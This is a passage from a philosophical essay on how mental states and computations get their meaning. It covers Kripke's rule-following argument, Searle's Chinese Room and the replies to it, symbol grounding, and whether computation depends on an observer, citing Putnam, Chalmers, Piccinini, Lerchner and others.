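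Kripke has several objections to the natural answer that she meant plus because she was *disposed* to say 125, even before anyone asked. Her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that she would die before hearing the end of them. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, her dispositions fit some function other than addition, and on this account her answers would be correct. Appealing to what she would say if she made no mistakes doesn't help, because we can't identify her mistakes without already knowing which function she meant. Causal theorists had the same trouble describing ideal conditions. Kripke adds that what she meant determines what she *should* say, while a disposition concerns only what she *will* say.

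An account based on functions can distinguish what a thing is for from what it actually does. Millikan replied to Kripke in 1990 with the example of male hoverflies, which chase passing females by turning at an angle that depends on how the target moves across their field of view. The turns of past males fit countless rules, including quus-like rules that prescribe different turns only for movements no male has ever met. Millikan argues that a hoverfly's purpose is to follow the rule that explains its ancestors' success, which rules out the quus-like rules because their extra clause explains none of that success.

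Evolution did not select people for adding 68 and 57, so the woman's case has to rely on what she learned. Suppose she learned by adding up sacks of grain. Her answers worked because they matched the number of sacks in two heaps together, and that number is the sum, however large the heaps are. The quus rule gave the same answers only because its definition copies addition for small numbers. That is a good reason to prefer plus, if there are objective facts about which explanation is better. The sceptic will reply that our word "sum" in this explanation is open to the same doubt. But that doubt applies to every explanation, including those in physics, so it is not a special problem for explanations that appeal to functions.

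Kripke offered a sceptical answer on Wittgenstein's behalf, although many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein held it. On this view, no fact about the woman makes it true that she meant plus. We may still *say* that she means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough, and this practice is useful because it tells us whom to trust with sums. Kripke allows that Robinson Crusoe can follow rules alone on his island, but only in the sense that we judge him by our own criteria. If this is right, even what a person means by "plus" has no standard apart from a community that judges it.

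### Directedness without content

In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin accept that biological functions direct an animal's responses at things in the world, and that these responses can go wrong. They deny that this gives the animal's states any content, which for them requires representing the world as being a certain way. They call this simpler directedness "Ur-intentionality".

Hutto and Myin's view would make the argument about the frog unnecessary. The review of *Evolving Enactivism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that they cite Fodor's point that natural selection depends on the number of flies a frog catches, not on the description under which it catches them. Fodor saw this as a problem about which content the frog's state has. Hutto and Myin conclude that the frog aims at the fly without representing it under any description.

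They have two main reasons. First, they think the frog's sensitivity to certain signs and the history of that sensitivity fully explain what it does, without our adding that one of its states is true or false. Second, they think truth requires a special kind of standard, like the ones language users accept when they hold themselves to something beyond their own responses. On their view, content first arose when people developed certain social practices, and each child acquires it by mastering those practices.

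This looks circular, since people need to think to take part in a practice. Hutto and Myin reply that people need only contentless thinking to begin with. Other critics say that if selection can't produce content, social practices can't either. Hutto and Myin answer that they can draw on more sciences than their rivals, including anthropology and developmental psychology, but they present their account only as a sketch.

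A blog post, *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, suggests that only the labels have changed, and asks whether we may call the frog's states "schmepresentations". Hutto once held a view between the two, arguing in an earlier paper that a suitably modest version of Millikan's theory gives simple states correctness conditions but not truth conditions.

The disagreement is only partly about the word "content". A heart that stops has failed without representing anything falsely, so failure alone isn't misrepresentation. In Shea's robot, however, the error has a size and a direction. The robot stops 2 metres short because *r* is 2 metres too high, and the motor may be working perfectly. Similarly, a healthy frog can snap at a pellet. Hutto and Myin could say that the faulty correlation and the wiring explain the 2-metre error without mentioning truth. But even then, the value *r* should have had depends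 on where the robot is and the function its history has given it, not on how anyone interprets *r*.

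## Searle's Chinese Room: symbols that mean nothing to the machine

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program answers that he didn't, although the story doesn't state this. The program relies on a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants.

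Some researchers concluded that a computer running such a program literally understands the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) calls this view "strong AI". He does not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

### The man in the room

Searle imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese. Someone gives him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes. Then he gets a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he returns answers, but he knows none of this.

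They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the usual way. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that people outside can't tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's and find them as good as his English ones. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, while for the Chinese one he knows only which squiggles go with which.

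Searle concludes that he could run any program for answering questions in Chinese and still not understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so the program doesn't make the computer understand Chinese either.

### The premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out a more general argument that Searle gave in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
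2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Form alone does not amount to content and is not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not, by itself, enough for having a mind.

A program is formal in the sense that its rules identify symbols by their shape, not their meaning. Logicians do something similar when they invent an artificial language. They first list the symbols and the rules for rearranging them, and only later, if at all, give the symbols a meaning. Searle's third premise is that form and meaning are also independent in everything that runs a program, and the room is his evidence for it.

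Searle also holds that brains cause minds, a claim he made in 1980 and listed as a separate premise in 1990. He concludes that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. This conclusion doesn't identify which of a brain's powers are needed, and presumably not all of them are.

### Who the characters mean something to

One early objection was that the symbols in the room have meaning because they are Chinese characters, so the man's work with them is meaningful too, whether he knows it or not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replied that this meaning exists only in the minds of people such as the Chinese speakers outside. The characters' meaning is therefore derivative, and Searle is asking whether running the program gives anything in the room a meaning of its own.

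We can apply the test of taking the readers away. Suppose nobody had ever spoken Chinese and the slips of paper came under the door by chance. The man would match the same shapes and hand back the same replies, but the replies would no longer be about hamburgers. Or suppose another community used the same characters to write about football and, by an enormous coincidence, his replies also made sense as answers to its questions. Nothing he does would determine whether the replies were about hamburgers or football.

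Müller (2009) gives a real and much simpler example in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*. Engineers can describe the same set of switches as adding two binary digits, ignoring the carry, or as computing the logical operation "exclusive or". The switches work the same way under both descriptions. Similarly, the word "End" on a washing machine's display means something to its owner but not to the machine.

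The man in Searle's room understands the English rules. A computer has no counterpart to this understanding, because nobody inside it reads the program. So Searle thinks that if the man can't learn from the rules what the Chinese symbols mean, a computer can't learn it from its program either.

### Whether something other than the man understands

Searle first considers the systems reply. Its defenders grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese but argue that the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. They compare the man to a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which doesn't understand Chinese either.

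Searle answers by having the man memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The man now contains the whole system but still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

This is a poor inference, because a part of a person can sometimes do what the person can't. As the philosopher Jack Copeland points out, a part of someone's brain may solve the difficult equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although the person couldn't solve them if asked. Searle also finds it absurd that adding bits of paper to a man could produce understanding, since paper adds nothing to the powers of his brain. A letter in The New York Review of Books replies that nobody thinks it does; the claim is that the whole system has powers the man lacks.

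Searle's other objection is stronger. He asks what reason there is, apart from its good answers, to think that the system understands. If the reason is just that it takes in information, runs a program and gives out information, then a stomach might understand too, because people can describe digestion in those terms. Defenders of the system could reply that a stomach doesn't hold conversations, but the dispute is about whether holding a conversation is enough for understanding. Neither the man's ignorance nor the system's fluency shows whether the system understands.

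In a variation called the virtual-mind reply, running the program creates a new mind that is neither the man nor the room. The American philosopher David Cole supports this by imagining that someone outside asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle, the man in the room. A single program might even produce answers in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language and a denial in each of knowing the other. One mind could hardly have both sets of beliefs. Cole infers that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than the man, so the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that there is no understanding.

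That conclusion is reasonable but conditional. A puppeteer can give two puppets different life stories without creating two minds, and Cole's examples don't show that anyone in the room really remembers breakfast.

Many people can't believe that a man and some paper could understand Chinese. Paul and Patricia Churchland, who work on the philosophy of neuroscience, warn against relying on this reaction. They imagine someone who waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. A slow, clumsy version of a process can thus mislead us about the process, but this doesn't show that Searle is wrong. Physicists had a well-tested theory that explained why the room stayed dark, and there is no comparable theory of how a program would produce understanding.

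### Putting the room inside a robot

Someone who has never left the room might well not know what a hamburger is. Most of us know because we have seen, cooked or eaten one, or heard about them from people who have. The robot reply is therefore to put the computer in a robot with a camera and movable arms, so that its symbols are causally linked to the things they stand for.

Searle responds by putting himself inside the robot. In his 1980 version, some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some of those he gives out move the robot's arms and legs, but he knows neither fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the story with binary digits on a paper tape instead of Chinese symbols from the camera. If more light falls on one point of the camera's sensor, the digits might change from 00100001 to 01010100. The man looks up the new digits in his rule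 book. He doesn't know that they record brightness, or even that there is a camera. Searle argues that the camera only gives him more symbols to manipulate.

Searle also thinks that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes his main point. Strong AI is the view that running the right program is enough for a mind, and the robot reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He is right, but this matters only to defenders of strong AI, since causal theorists never thought that the program was enough.

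Fodor took that position in his 1980 reply. He agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having its beliefs, but held that a computer with the right causal connections could have beliefs about the world. He admitted that nobody knew which connections those were. He argued that Searle had shown at most that a link running through a little man in the robot's head is the wrong one, which doesn't mean that every link is wrong.

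Fodor is right as a point of logic, but he needs to explain what is wrong with the little man. If the man never makes a mistake, the robot's arms respond to hamburgers just as they would if a chip did his job, and it would be odd if replacing the chip with him took away the robot's beliefs. Fodor later argued that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with nobody in between, so the man in the room isn't running the program. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received.

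A better reply leaves the man in place and denies that his ignorance matters. Suppose that a man inside Shea's robot reads the numbers *r* and *t* from two dials, subtracts one from the other, and turns a crank by the resulting amount. He doesn't know that the robot moves. If *r* is too high, the robot still stops short of the power source. If the robot's history and position gave *r* content when a circuit did the subtraction, they still do when the man does it. Causal and functional theories don't require any part of a system to know what its states are about. For example, they don't require the neurons in a mouse's eye to know about hawks.

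Searle could answer that there is then nobody for whom *r* means anything. But this assumes that a state has content only if it means something to a conscious subject, which the thought experiment doesn't show. He could also fairly point out that representing a position on a line is much less than understanding Chinese. Defenders of the robot reply need to explain both how simple states get their content and how a system could build an understanding of language from them.

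Some critics think that the man would eventually work out what the symbols mean. The British philosopher Tim Crane argues that if Searle began acting in the world of Chinese speakers, he would soon realise what their symbols stood for. In a reply to his critics, Searle accepted that if a rule told him to pass the salt whenever someone held up a certain sign, he would soon guess what the sign meant and start to learn Chinese. But Searle can always describe the robot so that the man inside never finds out what his symbols do. Crane's case shows how a person might learn a language, but a computer has no person inside it to guess what the symbols mean.

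### Whether a running program is only form

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of cognitive science, disputes the first premise. She argues that a program has "a toehold in semantics" because it makes a machine do things. She means causal semantics, in which an instruction's meaning lies in what it makes the machine do. In a robot, the program's effects could extend to physical objects, such as a hamburger.

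Other critics also distinguish running a program from having one. Dennett remarks that a program lying on a shelf can't add. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false because following a recipe involves flour and an oven as well as words.

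Searle accepts that computers cause things to happen, but he argues that the same program can run on very different materials. He cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed that a computer could be made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. The stones and a silicon chip have different physical powers, and the program guarantees only that each step leads to the next. If understanding depends on some further power of the material, as the crumbliness of a cake depends on its ingredients, then the program doesn't guarantee understanding.

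On this interpretation the first premise still holds, but it concerns only what all machines running a given program have in common. They share more than marks on paper, because in each of them states cause other states in the same pattern. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles rather than their material, think such a pattern could be enough for a mind. Searle still needs the Chinese Room to show that they are wrong, so he still has to answer the systems reply.

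Searle also argues that we shouldn't expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, since a simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But some simulations do reproduce the thing they simulate. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions that lets someone who doesn't know chess produce chess moves. If those moves checkmate an opponent, the opponent has really lost. The comparison with rain helps Searle only if understanding is more like getting wet than like winning at chess, and he needs a separate argument for that.

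Boden's own claim about a toehold is less convincing for a machine with no links to the outside world. Müller observes that a vending machine takes in coins, goes through steps and releases a can without having to understand any rule. A computer processor is far more complicated, but it too does what its construction makes it do. If an instruction had meaning simply because it makes a processor do something, a coin would mean "release a can" to the vending machine. Boden's argument is stronger when the program's effects include the robot's dealings with hamburgers, but then she relies on the robot reply.

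### The symbol grounding problem

One can also attack the third premise directly, by arguing that symbols get their meaning from one another. The American computer scientist William Rapaport argues that understanding is a special form of syntax, in which a system links words to concepts that are also symbols. One of a computer's states might represent kiwis, for example, because it is linked to the states for "bird" and "flightless".

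In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad explained why links of this sort seem insufficient. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. If she already speaks English, she may eventually decipher the definitions by using what she knows about languages and the world, as scholars have done with ancient scripts. But if Chinese is to be her first language and the dictionary is all she has, every definition leads only to more meaningless marks. Harnad thought a computer that only manipulates symbols is in this position. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself, rather than only to the people who interpret them.

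Harnad proposed building symbols from two kinds of non-symbolic representation. *Iconic* representations are analogue copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, and they let a system judge how alike two things are. *Categorical* representations keep only the features that distinguish members of a category from other things, which lets the system recognise a horse as a horse. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn which features to keep.

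The system then attaches a name to each category. These names are its basic symbols, which it can combine to form others. If it has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, we can tell it that a zebra is a horse with stripes. It could then recognise a zebra the first time it saw one, although it had learned the word from a description. So we can learn most of our words from a dictionary, provided we have learned some of them by other means.

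This explains how a symbol could be connected with horses without a person to interpret it, but Harnad still faces the disjunction problem. If the network sometimes applies the symbol to a donkey in poor light, he needs a reason to call this a mistake. If the network learned from examples that people had labelled, the standard of correctness may also come from those people rather than from the network.

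Müller thinks that computation alone can't solve the grounding problem. If a mind computes with symbols that already have meaning, that meaning can't have come from computation. If its symbols have no meaning, it has no way to ground them. The word "gold", for example, has causal connections with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as with the metal. According to Müller, only someone who already wants to refer to the metal can pick out the right connection. He concludes that anyone who believes the mind is a computer must also believe that some meaning is innate.

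The first half of this dilemma is hard to dispute. The second half assumes that only a thought can select one causal connection from the rest. Theories based on function hold that natural selection or learning can do this, and if they are right, a system could acquire its first meanings without already having any. Harnad can also avoid the dilemma, because he never claimed that computation alone grounds symbols. His icons and feature detectors depend on physical contact with the world.

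Harnad has defended Searle against the systems reply, and in 2012 he argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding a word. If he is right, a robot could find, name and correctly describe a hamburger without understanding "hamburger" as we do. One could agree with Harnad about feeling and still hold that the robot's symbol is *about* hamburgers.

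### Machines with a history

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he says we are machines. He says an artificial copy of a nervous system could also think if it were sufficiently like ours, and that whether something with a different chemistry could think is an empirical question. He allows that a digital computer can think, in the sense that a brain can be described as a computer. But he denies that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program.

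If the argument is sound, it therefore rules out one source of meaning. Searle often goes further and says that a programmed computer understands nothing. That also requires that nothing else about the computer gives its states content. This is plausible for Schank's program, since all its information about restaurants came from its programmers and it had never interacted with a restaurant.

It is less plausible for a version of Shea's robot that learned where to recharge. We could copy its program and all its stored numbers onto an identical new machine. Both would run the same program, but only the old robot would have a past in which stopping at the power source had kept it going. On Shea's theory, the old robot's states could represent its position, but the new robot's states could not yet do so, apart from any content they get from a designer. Someone who holds this view can accept all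 of Searle's premises, including that form is not enough for content, and still think that some computers have states with a meaning of their own.

Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, because people do the adding, using the machines. But his theory seems to allow a machine to have genuine beliefs if it learned in the right way.

The argument also assumes that a computer manipulates symbols according to formal rules regardless of who observes it. Searle later came to doubt this, arguing that physics contains no syntax.

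## Whether computation itself depends on an observer

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer manipulates formal symbols and denied only that the symbols mean anything to it. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) dropped this assumption and argued that a circuit contains only voltages, which are 0s and 1s because someone counts them as such. He wrote that the Chinese Room had shown that meaning isn't intrinsic to syntax, and added that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics.

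If he is right, computation is observer-relative, meaning that it exists only in relation to someone who uses or interprets a machine. A machine's states might still get a meaning of their own from their causes or history, but not from the program the machine runs, because running a program would itself depend on someone's use or interpretation.

### Searle's wall

Turing defined computation in terms of a machine that reads and writes symbols such as 0 and 1 on a tape. A laptop contains no tape or numerals, so to decide whether something is a computer we look for states that we can *treat* as 0s and 1s. Almost any material can have such states, and Searle quotes writers who imagine computers made of water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats, mice and cheese.

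Engineers can make carburettors out of different metals, but not out of just any material, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. Searle thinks computers are different because something counts as a computer if we can assign 0s and 1s to its states in the right way, and its physical make-up matters only because it must allow this assignment.

Searle concludes, first, that everything is a computer. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. His second conclusion is that nothing is a computer because of its physics alone.

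Searle admits that a stricter definition of computation, such as one that requires a program's states to cause one another, would probably exclude the wall. But he thinks computation would still depend on an observer, and he compares computers to chairs. We might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they wouldn't function as chairs until someone used or regarded them as chairs. Similarly, we might find a pattern of events in a brain that matched the steps of a text editor, but the brain would be computing only if someone interpreted the pattern as a computation.

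Being a chair does depend on people using the object as a seat. In the same address, however, Searle says that hearts pump blood as a plain matter of fact, so he needs a reason to think computing is more like being a chair than like pumping. His reason is that "syntax" doesn't name a physical feature such as mass. But physics has no term for hearts either, and as Endicott pointed out, a feature can be real without having a definition in physical terms.

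Searle also argues that computation needs a user. Dennett and others explain how a computer can multiply 6 by 8 without an intelligent agent inside it by dividing the task into simpler ones. The machine multiplies by adding 6 repeatedly, it adds by following rules for binary digits, and it follows those rules using parts that only switch between 0 and 1. Searle asks what makes even these states 0s and 1s. He argues that we interpret a computer's states that way when we use it, but a brain has no user to interpret its states.

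But one part of a system can respond to another without interpreting it. In Shea's robot, the motor's speed depends on the difference between two inner states, but the motor doesn't interpret either state. Searle could reply that a nail also responds to a hammer. The distance it moves into a board depends on the force of the blow and the density of the wood, yet nobody thinks the nail computes that distance. His critics therefore have to explain why a computer's responses count as computation when a nail's don't.

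### One gate, two functions

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend a view like Searle's with the example of a logic gate, one of the simple circuits that make up a computer. The gate has two input wires and one output wire. The output is at 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and at 0 volts otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V stands for 1 | If 5 V stands for 0 |
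|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

Some logic gates output 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. If 5 volts stands for 1, such a gate computes the logical function AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 5 volts stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that the function a circuit computes depends on how an observer maps its voltages onto logical values.

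They are right that nothing in the gate makes it AND rather than OR, just as nothing in a camera's four bytes makes them brightness rather than text. But relabelling can't turn the gate into every function. If we label each of the three wires separately, there are eight possible labellings, which give eight different functions, including "not both" and "neither". None of them is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The gate's output is at one level in one row of the table and at the other level in three rows, whereas "exclusive or" needs two rows at each level, and no change of labels can produce that. There are sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs, so half of them are wrong descriptions of this gate however we label its voltages.

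Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that larger circuits allow fewer consistent interpretations, but add that every interpretation still depends on a choice about which voltages count as which value.

Searle doubts that such patterns explain anything by themselves. He admits that we often explain what a computer does by naming its program. For example, the J key can move the cursor down a line in the text editor vi but types a letter in Emacs, so the fact that the computer is running vi may explain why the cursor moved. Searle says that these explanations rely on what the programmer intended. But a bug in vi that nobody intended can explain the computer's behaviour just as well. He is right that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware, but it can still explain what the computer does, in the same way that a door key's shape explains why it opens the door even though the shape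 has no causal powers beyond those of the metal.

### Putnam's rock

Searle asserted, without showing how, that his wall runs WordStar. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam had already argued in detail for a similar claim about finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for what follows each state.

Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is lying in the morning sun, and we record four successive states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, as it gets warmer. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through the sequence A, B, A, B, alternating just as the automaton does.

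We could equally well define A as "s₁ or s₄", B as s₂ and C as s₃. Then the same rock, on the same morning, has run an automaton that cycles through three states. Because the rock keeps getting warmer and never repeats a state, we can always group its states to fit the run we want.

Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs or outputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, he reached a weaker conclusion about automata that do have them, which is that a system that produces the right outputs implements all of the infinitely many automata that would produce the same outputs. This would be a problem for functionalists, who think that two systems can behave alike and still differ in their internal organisation, as a person differs from a machine that looks up its answers in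 an enormous table.

Copeland objects that whoever groups the rock's states must know the automaton's run beforehand. Nobody could use the rock to find out what the automaton will do next, whereas people use calculators because they don't know the answers.

### Steps that a machine never takes

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?*, replies to Putnam that a real implementation must also get right the transitions it never happens to go through. The alternating automaton goes from A to B whenever it is in A, but if the rock were in state s₁ in the evening, it would get colder instead of moving on to s₂. On a causal account such as Chalmers's, it also matters that the sun's heat, rather than s₁, causes s₂.

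A clock is a better candidate than the rock, because each position of its hands reliably leads to the next. If that were enough, we could group the clock's positions to match a run of a long, complicated program. Chalmers therefore also requires each part of the computation to have its own physical part. A three-digit binary counter, for example, goes from 000 to 001, then 010, and so on. If someone changes only the middle digit when the counter is at 000, it jumps to 010 and then goes to 011. A clock has no part that corresponds to the middle digit, so nobody can change that digit alone.

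Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini have proposed a further test. In a real computation, the particular physical state should be no more informative about the run than the computational state is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with a similar rock, which fails the test. Someone who knows that the rock is in physical state s₃ knows that it has reached the third step, while someone who knows only that it is in computational state A knows less. A logic gate passes if it responds the same way to 4.9 volts as to 5.1.

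These requirements rule out the claim that Searle's wall or Putnam's rock runs every program. Causal accounts such as Chalmers's still allow a rock to perform some very simple computation, and Chalmers accepts that everything does. Critics object that rocks and laptops then compute in the same sense, and Anderson and Piccinini proposed their stricter test to separate things that compute from things that don't. Chalmers can answer that rocks and laptops perform very different computations. The same answer applies to Searle's nail, which lacks a calculator's many parts that affect one another in the pattern arithmetic requires. Even if everything computes, it doesn't follow that computation depends on an observer, since everything also has a temperature and temperature doesn't depend on an observer.

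### Computation as a convention

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, defends Putnam's generous standard and argues that Chalmers's causal requirement excludes genuine computations. Turing's 1936 model of computing was a person following instructions with pencil and paper. Schweizer works through a machine with four instructions, which adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s and then returns to the start. He sketches the tape at each step in a notebook and later types the same sequence into a word processor. No sketch causes the next one. Schweizer's understanding of the instructions has causes in his brain, but he sees no reason to expect those causes to mirror the machine's structure. Yet anyone can check from the sketches that he carried out the computation correctly.

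The example shows that the marks on the page don't have to cause one another. But the person who makes them is part of the system, and if the row had been longer, Schweizer would have drawn different steps. Suppose a leaking pen had made the same marks by chance. They would look like the record of a computation, much as the ant's track looks like Churchill, but it seems wrong to say that anything had computed. Schweizer apparently has to say that the pen computed, because he thinks the right sequence of states is enough for computation.

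Schweizer concludes that computation is a conventional kind rather than a natural one. He thinks we take a "computational stance" towards things when it is useful, just as Dennett says we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when that is useful. An engineer may describe a parking-ticket dispenser as a finite-state automaton without knowing how it works inside. We could describe a stone in the same way, on Schweizer's view, but we would rarely gain anything by it. He adds that dividing voltages into 0s and 1s is an idealisation, because voltages vary continuously. Describing a machine as a computer also adds a standard of correctness that isn't found in its physics.

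Geographers also idealise when they decide how much water must separate an island from the mainland, but they don't create the island. If describing a laptop as a computer helps us predict what it will do, but describing a stone as one doesn't, the two must differ in some way. Schweizer says people designed the laptop to fit the description. That explains how the difference arose, but the difference now exists whether or not anyone cares about it.

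His point about correctness is harder to answer. A calculator that gives the wrong sum still obeys the laws of physics. On Chalmers's account, it seems to have correctly computed some function other than addition.

### Functions and contents

Piccinini explains computing mistakes in terms of functions. On his mechanistic account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a computer is a system of organised parts that has the function of processing its states according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of, so the same computation could run on voltages or cogs. Rocks don't compute, because their parts have no functions. A stomach has functions but doesn't compute either, because its functions depend on the chemistry of food. A damaged calculator that answers 46 when someone asks for 6 × 8 has made a mistake because it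 has failed to perform its function.

An ordinary calculator gets its functions from the people who design and use it, so Searle and Schweizer may be right that it makes mistakes only in relation to people. But Searle was asking about brains, and if natural selection or learning can give an animal's states functions, it can presumably give some of the animal's neurons the function of computing something without an interpreter.

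Bishop and Nasuto object that natural selection favours a mechanism because of what it does for the animal, and that the same mechanism, with the same role, will fit several incompatible computational descriptions. The gate with two voltage levels is weak evidence for this, because its AND and OR descriptions differ only in which voltage is labelled 1. A gate with three levels is better evidence. Suppose its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both inputs are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If high and medium both count as 1, it computes OR. High stands for 1 in both descriptions, and each is correct for every combination of inputs, including those that never occur.

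The philosopher Oron Shagrir holds that the content of a system's states helps determine which computation it performs. Suppose an animal has a three-level gate with one input from each eye. If only a high level represents a predator, the gate computes AND, because its output represents a predator only when both inputs do. If a medium level also represents a predator, the gate computes OR.

On this view, computation depends on an observer only if content does. If causes or functions give the animal's states their content, nobody has to interpret the gate. But the view is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain meaning by computation, because if states need content before they can take part in a computation, computing can't be what first gives them content.

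Critics of such views reply that computer scientists define computation without mentioning representation. It may also be possible to choose between AND and OR without knowing what the animal's states represent. If its legs move only when the output is high, then medium and low outputs have the same effect on what it does, so AND is the better description.

### Whether symbols need a mapmaker

Arguments about conscious machines revived the dispute in 2026. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, argues that computation can't produce consciousness because it already depends on a conscious being. When a circuit represents a 1, a transistor settles at about 5 volts, which is a physical event. Lerchner says that someone, whom he calls the "mapmaker", must also assign that state to a symbol from a fixed set, such as 0 and 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is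 also a physical event, but it doesn't affect the computation because, in his view, the mapmaker has decided to treat both voltages as the same symbol.

He supports this, against Piccinini, with the example of a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series is a melody under one interpretation, the same melody backwards under another, and a stream of share prices under a third. Nothing about the voltages favours any of these interpretations. Bishop and Nasuto give a similar case, in which an artist uses a chess program to control a strip of coloured lamps, with a colour for each piece. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it.

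Both examples show that people decide whether a voltage stands for a musical note or a lamp stands for a bishop. However, the chess program goes through the same steps in either use, and a fixed series of voltages leaves out what the device would do if one of them were different. The examples also don't show that a mapmaker has to group the voltages. If 2.0 and 2.1 volts have the same effect on the next transistor, the circuit's construction already groups them. Similarly, the drinks machine responds the same way to quarters and slugs, whether or not anyone has classed them together.

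Lerchner also holds that the mapmaker must have experiences. To form the concept of red, he says, an agent has to experience red things and extract what those experiences have in common. A program that sorts pictures by colour finds only a dense region in a space of numbers. He therefore puts physics first, then consciousness, then concepts, then computation, and infers that consciousness can't come from computation because computation comes later.

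The inference assumes that there can be no concepts without experience. Causal and functional theorists deny this, and nothing about circuits shows that they are wrong. Even if only conscious beings can have the *concept* of computation, it doesn't follow that computation requires them, just as planets existed before there were thinkers to have the concept of a planet.

Lerchner argues that sensors don't remove the need for a mapmaker. When a robot detects heat, its sensor produces a continuous voltage, a converter that someone has calibrated turns the voltage into a number, and the program deals only with numbers. This argument resembles Searle's answer to the robot reply. But the calibration is part of the robot's physical history, and the converter would keep working the same way even if everyone forgot what it was for.

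Lerchner also concedes, as Searle did not, that a robot with sensors solves the part of the symbol grounding problem that concerns reference, since its symbols correspond to things outside it. But he denies that this gives the robot any experience, which shifts the argument from meaning to consciousness. He compares the robot to a weather model, which doesn't become the atmosphere when we connect it to live instruments. The comparison is relevant to whether the robot has experiences, but a weather model can be *about* a storm without being one, and its forecasts can be wrong. Perhaps it is about storms only because of the meteorologists who use it, but that would need a different argument.

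### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, answer Lerchner by separating three things that we do when we describe a system as computing:

- We choose *labels*, for example by calling a voltage "1" or a series of voltages a melody.
- We choose a *partition*. This includes deciding where the system ends, which of its variables to measure and which interventions to consider. A neuroscientist might describe brain cells by how often they fire or by the voltage across their membranes.
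- We identify a *grain*, which is how finely to divide the system's states.

Ma and Kanai hold that only the labels are entirely up to the observer. Calling 5 volts "0" instead of "1" changes no prediction about the circuit, so it can't turn out to be mistaken. But a partition can be mistaken, for example if a scientist treats two groups of cells as one unit and then finds that stimulating one has quite different effects from stimulating the other. She then has reason to divide them. Ma and Kanai think that once she has a good partition, the system's own dynamics determine the grain.

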